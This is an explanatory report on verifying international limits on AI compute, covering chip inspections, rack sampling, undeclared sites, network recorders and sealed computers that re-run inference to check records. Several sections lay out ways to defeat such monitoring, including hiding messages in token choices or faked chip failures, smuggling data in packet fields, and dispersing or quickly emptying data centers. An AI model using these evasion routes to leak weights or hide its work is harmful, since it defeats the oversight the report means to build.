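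Inspectors can also look at how the chips are connected. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting data exchange by dividing a site into groups of perhaps 128 chips. Connections inside a group might carry 400 billion bits a second or more, while connections between groups might carry only a million bits a second. At the lower speed, sending one copy of Mistral Large 4 between groups would take months, and groups that train a model together usually exchange updates of about that size many times. Inspectors could check the cables and switches by eye and use cameras to detect later changes. They might also need to put each group in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

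Inspectors would learn more about how the chips are used from this check than from a count. But it would slow some permitted work, such as generating video, and developers are getting better at training models over slow connections.

### Designing a site for inspection

Many of the secrets at risk in these checks are colocated secrets, which are kept at the inspected site but have nothing to do with the rule inspectors are enforcing. The United States Navy protected such secrets in 1961 by leaving sensitive code equipment off its Antarctic supply ships. A data center's owner can similarly keep unrelated secrets away from inspectors when choosing where to build and what to put inside.

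Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers at sensitive military facilities, because inspections there could reveal military secrets. They also recommend keeping AI chips apart from other computing. This separation makes power readings easier to interpret, and in an emergency the operator could cut off the AI chips without stopping a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

The same idea can guide the layout inside. An operator could put regulated training in its own hall, with a separate entrance, power meter, cooling system and network room. Inspectors would walk from the entrance to the racks along a corridor with no offices or control room. Serial numbers could face the aisle, so inspectors could read most of them without opening a cabinet. Engineers would work in another building, which inspectors counting chips would have no reason to enter.

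Separation would prevent a cloud company from moving jobs freely among all its machines, and existing sites are expensive to rebuild. A host could also do forbidden work in the ordinary halls, so inspectors would need some right to confirm that those halls contained no large group of AI chips. A quick look and a power reading might be enough, because inspectors would not need to know what the other computers did.

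*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes separation much further. Its draft treaty would bring AI chips together in monitored facilities and ban any group of chips elsewhere with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An inspector who found a larger group at an ordinary office or military base could establish a violation without learning what the chips were doing. However, every university, hospital or army that wanted more computing power than that would have to run its work in a building open to inspectors.

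### Checking a sample of racks

A large site may have too many racks to check individually. Suppose it has 10,000, and 2 percent of them, or 200, break the declaration because they contain more chips than the operator reported, or better ones. Under random selective access, inspectors would draw racks by lot. Each draw has a 98 percent chance of missing the violation, so the chance that *n* checks find at least one bad rack is

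1 − 0.98ⁿ

Inspectors would have about a 64 percent chance of catching this violation if they checked 50 racks, about 87 percent if they checked 100 and about 95 percent if they checked 150. Checking 150 racks out of 10,000 would leave 98.5 percent of them untouched.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a bad rack, that racks are drawn at random from the full set, and that nobody can change a rack after it is drawn. The table shows how much the results depend on the first assumption and on the size of the violation.

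| Racks checked | 2% bad, every check reliable | 2% bad, each check finds half | 0.2% bad, every check reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 18% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | 26% |

If convincing forgeries fool inspectors half the time, the inspectors need about 300 checks to reach 95 percent confidence. If only 20 racks are bad, they need nearly 1,500 checks.

The inspectors should draw one rack at a time, or seal all the selected racks immediately. If they announced all 150 racks in the morning and reached the last one in the evening, technicians would have a day to swap its contents. The inspectors should also draw from a floor plan they have checked themselves, since racks in a hall left off the plan cannot be selected.

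Whether a 95 percent chance of detection is good enough depends on what the missed racks could do. If each rack holds 32 chips, 200 racks hold 6,400, more than the 3,800 on which Mistral says it trained Large 4. A violation involving only 2 percent of a very large site could therefore be enough to train a capable model. Repeated visits help if the violation continues. Three visits with 50 fresh draws each give the same 95 percent chance as one visit with 150, and a host that passes the first visit still risks detection at the next two.

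### Sites that nobody has declared

All of these methods require inspectors to know which building to enter. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers as a separate problem from the use of known ones, and a government that wants to cheat has good reason to prefer an unlisted building.

Wasil and colleagues survey ways to look for such buildings from outside. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and detect heat. Analysts can study power grids, customs records and large payments, and employees can report what they have seen. Each method can be evaded. A government could put the data center underground, release its heat into a large body of water or place it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention. It could also buy chips through shell companies and employ few people.

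A huge data center would still be hard to hide, but a violator may not need one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run split among 20 smaller sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. It would not stand out, because by a 2023 estimate about 500 data centers worldwide could already draw more than 10 megawatts. Even if spreading the work out added 30 percent to the cost, a government could afford it. Chips also become more efficient by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so six megawatts will support roughly two and a half times as much computing after two years.

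Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. In 2024 they counted fewer than 20 factories that made advanced AI chips. Inspectors could monitor each factory's output and follow the chips to declared sites. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and the number of machines that print circuits onto silicon.

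Tracking works better for new chips than for the millions that companies sold before anyone kept a central record. It must also be very accurate, because if governments located 99 percent of two million chips, the missing 20,000 would be enough for four hidden sites of 5,000 each. The records would show how many chips were missing but not where they had gone. Someone would then have to follow up on a rumor or a satellite image by asking to look inside a building.

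### Short notice and false accusations

A right to enter any suspected building at short notice makes it harder to keep a site hidden. But a government could also use this right for spying, by claiming that a rival's intelligence headquarters contained a secret data center. A slow procedure reduces this danger but gives a violator time to clear the site.

AI chips are quick to move. Five thousand H100s fit in 625 servers of about 130 kilograms each, or 81 tonnes, which a few large trucks could carry. In challenge inspections at undeclared chemical sites, 24 hours can pass between the warning to the host and the start of exit monitoring. A well-organized crew might empty a data center in that time. Inspectors at a chemical site can still look for residues on the walls, but chips leave none. Inspectors at an emptied data center would find oversized transformers and cooling pipes, which would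 be suspicious but would not prove what had been there.

AI inspections therefore need a shorter delay than chemical ones, and other protections against abuse. One is a quota like that in New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. A government that used one of its visits for spying would have one fewer for finding violations. Inspectors could also come from third countries, as they do under the chemical convention, although a rival could recruit one of them.

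The order of the search can also protect the host. Inspectors could begin at the power supply, because a building that can draw only 300 kilowatts cannot run more than about 250 H100s. After checking for generators and additional cables, they could rule out 5,000 hidden chips in such a building without seeing any offices. If the power supply could support thousands of chips, they would check the cooling system next and enter rooms only if the cooling was also sufficient.

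This procedure would clear most barracks, ministries and laboratories with little burden on the host. It would not clear an intelligence agency that lawfully had its own large data center, because the power supply would confirm the suspicion. The host would then have to let inspectors see what kind of chips were inside. Governments could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance to declare all such buildings, including secret ones, and to limit visits there to a few checks.

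### Letting an anomaly start the inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame great-power protection for the disuse of challenge inspections. Their proposal, published in June 2026 by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, would let unusual patterns in computing trigger an inspection automatically, without anyone having to make an accusation.

The proposed treaty organization would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud computing services, along with measurements that companies volunteered. It would inspect sites in person when the data showed an anomaly or a member state requested an inspection, and it would routinely visit the largest facilities.

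The proposal draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, international organizations supplied the inspectors in 47 percent of cases, and used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. These figures help in judging what governments might accept because they reflect what governments have agreed to, but they don't measure which methods caught violators, and none of the treaties covered AI.

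With an automatic trigger, no government has to reveal an intelligence source to justify a visit. An inspection is also less embarrassing for a company if everyone knows that harmless irregularities often trigger one. Automatic triggers could also discourage false accusations, since a state could not send inspectors to a rival's headquarters just by accusing the rival.

The difficulty is setting the trigger, which the Uppsala proposal leaves for later work. If the organization monitors 10,000 sites and ten of them hide forbidden work, a trigger that flags nine of the ten and 1 percent of the innocent sites each year would start about 109 inspections, 100 of them at innocent sites. That number is manageable, given that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, but each innocent site inspected would have to expose something. A stricter trigger that flagged only 0.1 percent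 of innocent sites would cause about ten false alarms a year, but it would probably also miss more violators.

The suspected government could also manipulate the data, since it may own the power company that supplies the figures, and it could keep each hidden site just below the threshold. A rival with access to the monitoring network could create an anomaly at a building it wanted inspectors to open. If the organization published its formula, violators could plan around it, but if it kept the formula secret, hosts would suspect that someone had chosen the targets.

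A powerful government could still undermine a trigger by demanding a high threshold during the negotiations, disputing the data afterward or refusing entry. But refusing a visit triggered by a formula would look worse than refusing one demanded by a rival, especially if the government had already admitted inspectors to other sites under the same formula. A reasonable compromise would be to respond to an anomaly first with questions and outside checks, and to send inspectors in only if the host could not explain it.

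### Rules that a chip count cannot check

When a site has very few chips, counting them can be enough to verify compliance. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models already exceeded in 2025. At an optimistic rate of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit. Inspectors who visited the site every few months would have little reason to ask what the chips were computing.

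At the same speed, 5,000 chips would reach the limit in less than two and a half days. The operator of a declared site that size could break the rule between inspections and return to permitted work with every chip in place, every seal intact and an ordinary electricity bill. Limits on the connections between chips would slow the violation, but counting the chips would not detect it.

Inspectors also can't tell from the hardware which data a developer used or whether its researchers were working on a forbidden training method. A company might rent chips in another country, and a count of chips at home would miss them.

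The purpose of a model is just as hard to see. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector who finds sarin has found a violation, but finding 5,000 declared chips only confirms the declaration. The inspector would have to examine the computation to know which kind of model the chips trained.

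## Can a computation be checked without revealing the model?

Under several proposals from 2025 and 2026, a sealed computer would repeat a small, random share of a data center's calculations to check what the declared chips had computed. It would report only whether each repeated calculation matched the operator's records, just as the information barriers designed for inspecting nuclear weapons report only the result of an agreed test.

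### Fingerprints of files

Before anyone repeats a calculation, the operator has to commit to what it ran without showing it. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short number that a public calculation produces from a file of any size. Under SHA-256, a common method, the 2.1 terabytes of Mistral Large 4 would give a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one of the model's trillion weights gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to make a second file with the same hash.

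An operator that hands over a model's hash today cannot pass off another model as the original next month. The hash reveals nothing about the weights to someone who lacks them, although anyone could recognize the hash of a model that is free to download. Short or predictable files need more protection, because a rival could hash every likely version and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

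### One record from start to finish

Suppose an agreement lets a data center run only models that have passed certain safety tests. On a Tuesday afternoon a customer sends one of these models a contract and asks for a summary. The request is 5,400 tokens long and the answer 600, which are about the average lengths in a large study of model use cited in Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). The exchange would go through these steps:

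1. Before the model goes into service, the operator hashes its weights and the software that runs it, and gives both hashes to the inspecting side.
2. The request enters the building, and the answer leaves it, through a recording device on the network cable. The device hashes each and sends the hashes to the inspecting side, which notes the time. The operator keeps the full text. It also logs which model and chips it used, and the random seed, a starting number that determines the model's random choices.
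3. A week later, the inspecting side draws this record by lot from its list of hashes. The operator could not have known on Tuesday that this one would come up.
4. The operator copies the request, the answer, the log entry and the model into a sealed computer at the site. The computer hashes what it receives. If the operator has substituted another model or altered the request, the hashes will differ from those it gave or the device sent earlier.
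5. The computer runs the model on the request again with the same settings. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, this takes about 2 × 100 billion × 6,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly a second's work for one fast AI chip.
6. The computer compares its answer with the recorded one, sends out the word "match" and erases its memory.

The inspecting side now knows that an approved model produced this answer, but it has not seen the contract, the summary or any of the weights. Checking one record reveals little about the others, but the arithmetic for checking racks also applies to records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

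A match shows only that the operator described the calculation truthfully. If the agreement also forbade certain uses, such as designing weapons, a second program in the sealed computer would have to check whether the exchange broke that rule. That program would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one innocent record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would produce about three false alarms, and an operator caught in a real violation could claim that the alarm was false. The two governments would need a way to settle such cases, and each investigation would probably expose more of the record than the original check did.

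### Why record the traffic?

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, describes a recording device that monitors the cables into and out of an AI cluster. It monitors the cables because secret work is of little use if its results cannot leave the building. An operator could still train a forbidden model on spare chips overnight. But to offer it to customers or copy it to another site, the operator would have to send data out through the cables, and the inspecting side could demand an explanation of anything that left.

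Cankaya and colleagues do not expect to stop every leak. An operator might, for example, send a coded message by faking a chip failure partway through an answer. Using failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3, they estimate that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 real failures a day. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where one breaks off can carry about 13 bits. An operator that controlled all these failures could therefore send about 1,250 bits a day.

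At that rate, sending out a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take about 37 million years. But an algorithmic secret of 100 characters takes up only 800 bits. An operator who used a forbidden model for research inside the building could send out one valuable finding in a day. The device is therefore much better at containing a secret model than at containing the model's findings. Cankaya and colleagues suggest checking the records for suspicious failure rates and adding other methods that measure how busy the chips are.

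### When honest calculations disagree

Repeating a calculation on an AI chip does not always give the same result, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101. An AI chip adds huge numbers of values in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference in rounding can change one word of an answer, which can then change every word after it.

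*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which engineers asked a large model the same question 1,000 times with its random choices switched off and got 80 different answers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs did not match exactly. If honest runs differed that often, a sealed computer that required exact matches would reject 640 of 3,200 honest records.

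One remedy is to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues give the operator and the checker the same random seed, so both should choose the same tokens, and more than 98 percent do match. For the rest, the method measures how much higher the checker's model scores its own token than the operator's. A few narrow disagreements are normal, but a steady pattern of them suggests the operator ran something else. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a version compressed to four bits per weight almost perfectly. If the operator also supplied compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough. For one model, a small change in how randomly it chose tokens was harder to detect when the operator and checker used different chips.

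Tolerance also gives a dishonest operator room to hide messages in its answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token without failing the check. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel carries

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

Mistral Large 4 could be leaked in about five days at that speed. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer, but it is by far the largest leak they found.

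Exact repetition would close this channel, and Cankaya argues that it is possible with ordinary software. In his tests, the same model and input gave identical results each time as long as the chip type, software and other conditions stayed the same. He traced the exceptions he found to certain operations that let parts of a chip add their results in whichever order they finish. Apart from the settings that control random choices, the operator would need to record five things:

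- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among the chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates Nvidia's chips on ordinary processors, so that the checker would not need the same hardware. For one part of a small model, Qwen3-4B, the program reproduced every intermediate value from four types of Nvidia chip. For the more complicated attention part, which relates each token to the others, it reproduced all 71 million values exactly. He estimates that repeating 3,200 average exchanges a day would take the raw computing power of about three large server processors, and repeating 32,000 very long ones would take about 275. Imitating the chips' rounding probably multiplies both figures by at least ten, to about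 30 and nearly 3,000 processors.

These results are strong evidence for the models and chips he tested, though all the chips were Nvidia's. The imitation program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, but he expects it to be straightforward to extend.

Other engineers are making the answers more stable. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from one model by keeping the order of addition the same regardless of the number of requests, with a performance loss of about 61.5 percent. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20 percent, and reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal loss for a similar method in its V4 model. *Vosti* (2026) lists DeepSeek and two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, among those that have put such methods into everyday use.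 Differences between chip types are harder to remove. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for one kind of model component.

### A rival's device on the network

Traffic usually reaches a data center encrypted, and Cankaya and colleagues would place the recording device just inside the point where it is decrypted. The device, which the inspecting side relies on and may have built, would then read every customer's request unencrypted, so the operator has to be sure that only hashes leave it.

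The proposed solution is a passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in an optical fiber into two copies and has no processor that anyone could reprogram. The recorder's only line to the inspectors passes through a splitter, so the operator receives a copy of everything the recorder sends. The operator also has the traffic that the recorder hashes, so it can calculate the hashes itself and detect anything else the recorder sends.

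The recorder might still send a message through the timing of its hashes or small changes in the light. To prevent this, the operator's device receives the hashes and sends them on at its own pace. The inspecting side has a splitter after that device, so it can check that the operator has not altered the hashes.

If the recorder produced one hash for each answer, a rival could also count the hashes to learn how many questions customers asked each hour. Producing one hash for all the traffic in each fixed interval would hide this, but an auditor would then have to rely on the operator's index to find a particular exchange, and check the index in the sealed computer.

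The operator might also use the network to smuggle information, by encoding it in the numbers that a sender may choose freely in each packet of data. The recorder therefore overwrites these with random numbers, but whichever side supplied the random numbers could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues have both sides supply numbers, which are then combined. Suppose the operator picks 1011 and the inspecting side picks 0110. Combining them digit by digit, with 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they agree, gives 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each must commit to its number before seeing the other's.

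### The problem of a computer both sides trust

The sealed computer's task is harder than the recorder's, because it has to hold the weights and run them. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data center, whose hardware and code both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues want small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure.

Rivals would find it hard to agree that any computer was safe. Someone could hide a flaw in a part of the chip design that another company supplied, alter the chemical treatment of the silicon, or swap a component during packaging. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review of chip manufacturing that found no single test gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. If inspectors discovered such a flaw after the chip was installed, a software update could not remove it.

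The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has published *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The design calls for repeating each calculation on several computers of different kinds, to avoid relying on any one of them. Each government could supply a computer it trusted and compare its result with that of the other government's computer. If both computers reported a match, neither government would have to trust the other's.

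The weights would still be on a computer that a rival had supplied, so the operator would have to control everything that left the room. The rival could program the computer to send out data coded in its verdicts. At one bit per verdict and 3,200 verdicts a day, sending the weights of Mistral Large 4 this way would take about 14 million years. Sending a one-sentence secret would take much less time, but every false verdict would contradict the operator's own machine and attract attention.

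A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed computer unnecessary. It proves mathematically that a calculation was correct while revealing nothing about the private inputs. The operator would produce the proof on its own machines, and the inspectors would check it on theirs, anywhere.

Producing these proofs is slow. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. That estimate may be too high because it assumes a separate pass for every token, and they note that a checker can run a finished answer through the model in one pass.

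*Seal, Then Sample* describes a faster method, which proves only a sample of the calculation. In a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters, the operator took about 13.9 hours for one answer, while checking took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. Almost all of the operator's time went on running the model in a special whole-number form, and sealing the calculation and producing the proof took only 21 minutes. The method divided the calculation into 163 pieces and proved five, so it had a 3 percent chance of catching a single false piece.

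Research groups have narrowed the gap in speed over the past two years. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), it is increasingly plausible that proofs will keep pace with leading models in the coming years. Another obstacle is that standard proofs of this kind hide the model's weights but not its architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR.

### Repeating a training run

A training run is harder to check than a model's answer to a question because it may take months rather than seconds, and each step depends on the one before. An auditor could avoid repeating the whole run if the operator saved the state of the model at regular intervals, hashed each saved state and gave the hashes to the inspecting side. The auditor would pick one interval at random, rerun the training from the saved state at its start and check that the result matched the next saved state.

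Repeating even one interval of training can take a lot of computation. Suppose 3,800 chips train a model and the operator saves its state every hour. Repeating one hour takes 3,800 chip-hours, or ten hours on 380 chips. A sealed computer with that many chips would be a small data center, which helps explain why Harack and colleagues want a whole facility that both sides have checked.

Checking a computation in smaller pieces would reduce the burden. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model, or train it further on new data. The company hashes the work in blocks, and the customer can check any block without repeating the others. However, the method accepts small numerical differences and relies on secure areas built into the chips, and a rival government might not trust the chips' manufacturer.

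Exact repetition is also less certain for training. Cankaya did not test training, and notes that some common training software uses the same kind of operation that made answers unpredictable in his tests. Critics of repeated calculation add that every component would have to behave identically, from the mathematical libraries to the system that feeds in the data, and that a single software update could change the results. If monitored hardware became slow and awkward, operators would have a reason to move serious work elsewhere. One counterargument is that developers of leading models already prefer predictable methods because they make training more stable. That makes exact repetition of training plausible, but nobody has shown it at the scale of a leading model.

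Governments could start with an easier rule. If a site claims only to run approved models, every answer should come from weights that never change. Answers from a secretly updated model would fail the check, so the auditor could enforce this rule without repeating any training.

### Plans and prototypes

The Oxford plan by Harack and colleagues is the broadest. Besides the mutually verified data center, it would place devices used only for verification in ordinary data centers. The plan allows for difficult conditions, such as developers learning to split training among many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues think governments could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for weapons that use AI to remain limited after the same effort. These are expert judgments,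 and a government would want test results before relying on them.

Baker and colleagues put less weight on any one device. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps, with analysis of the traffic
- sensors such as power meters, with repeated calculations
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
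- national intelligence

The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how loyal an operator's staff are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Engineers still need, for example, a test for code and data designed to pass a partial repeat while hiding a violation.

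The newer plans focus on equipment that engineers could add to existing sites. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their recorder to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The demonstration could involve just one server, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of equipping a site with 100,000 chips. They say the design still needs practical tests. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data center often carries 100 billion. Other companies have built faster versions of the individual parts, and stock exchanges already record their network traffic in similar ways.

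Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen's method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by Lucid Computing, a startup, where a government-funded team is attacking the verification equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This arrangement is closer to treaty conditions than a laboratory test with a cooperative operator, but the article gives no results from either project.

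| Design | What it would prove | What stays hidden | What someone must build | Estimate of time | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Data centers follow rules on training and using AI | Confidential work by companies and governments | Verification devices and a mutually verified data center | Up to five years of serious effort | None reported |
| Baker and colleagues | Declared models, data and code are genuine, and no large-scale use is missing | Models, data and code | Taps, sensors, enclosures and small trusted clusters | No date | None reported |
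| Cankaya and colleagues | Everything that leaves a site comes from declared work | All traffic; the inspecting side gets hashes | The recorder | A few months for a demonstration | Slow software simulation |
| *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* | Which calculation ran on which hardware, and when | Models and traffic | Recorders and several independent computers for audits | "Near term" | Exact repetition of answers, in Cankaya's separate tests |
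| Amodo | One rack's answers came from the declared model | Weights, customers' data and unrelated equipment | A pilot, now under way | None given | None reported |

Hashing is routine, and engineers have reproduced real models' answers closely and sometimes exactly. The recorder has only been designed and simulated, and the mutually verified data center and the room of rival computers are still only proposals. Nobody has shown all the parts working together against an operator determined to cheat.

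Some methods for commercial customers look cheap enough for constant use. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its records add less than 1 percent to the operator's costs and that checking them costs about 0.1 percent. The method is meant for customers who want proof that they received the computing they paid for. A state has more to gain from cheating, and can spend far more on it, than a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

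### What visitors would look at

Inspectors using these methods would not need to read a company's files or ask its researchers why a training run used fewer chips than the last. They would still have to enter the building, because the recorder is useful only if no data can bypass it. Cankaya and colleagues say their design depends on this condition, but they leave physical monitoring to others. A determined operator might send data out by radio, through the power lines or by varying the heat a machine gives off. A technician could also carry a model past every recorder on a portable drive.

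Inspectors would therefore follow each fiber from the outside wall to a recorder. They would look for antennas, spare cables and unexplained equipment on the power supply, and check the seals on the recorders and on the room with the sealed computer. Occasionally they might replace a splitter with a spare and take the old one to a laboratory to confirm that it was only glass. The operator's staff would want to examine everything the inspectors brought, as hosts did under the INF Treaty.

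Installing the equipment would be more intrusive than the later visits. Engineers from both sides would have to work close to the point where customers' traffic is decrypted, and would learn the layout of the operator's network. Once the recorders were running, inspectors could spend most of their time in a few small rooms.

Inspectors would need to reach those rooms quickly. If a recorder stopped sending hashes, the inspecting side could not tell a power failure from tampering until someone went to look. A five-day wait, like the one possible at an undeclared chemical site, would be long enough to send a secret model out through an unmonitored cable and reconnect the recorder. Inspectors stationed nearby could have anytime access to the recorders and the sealed computer, and managed access to the rest of the site. They would also need a right to enter other buildings to look for data centers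 that had no recorder.
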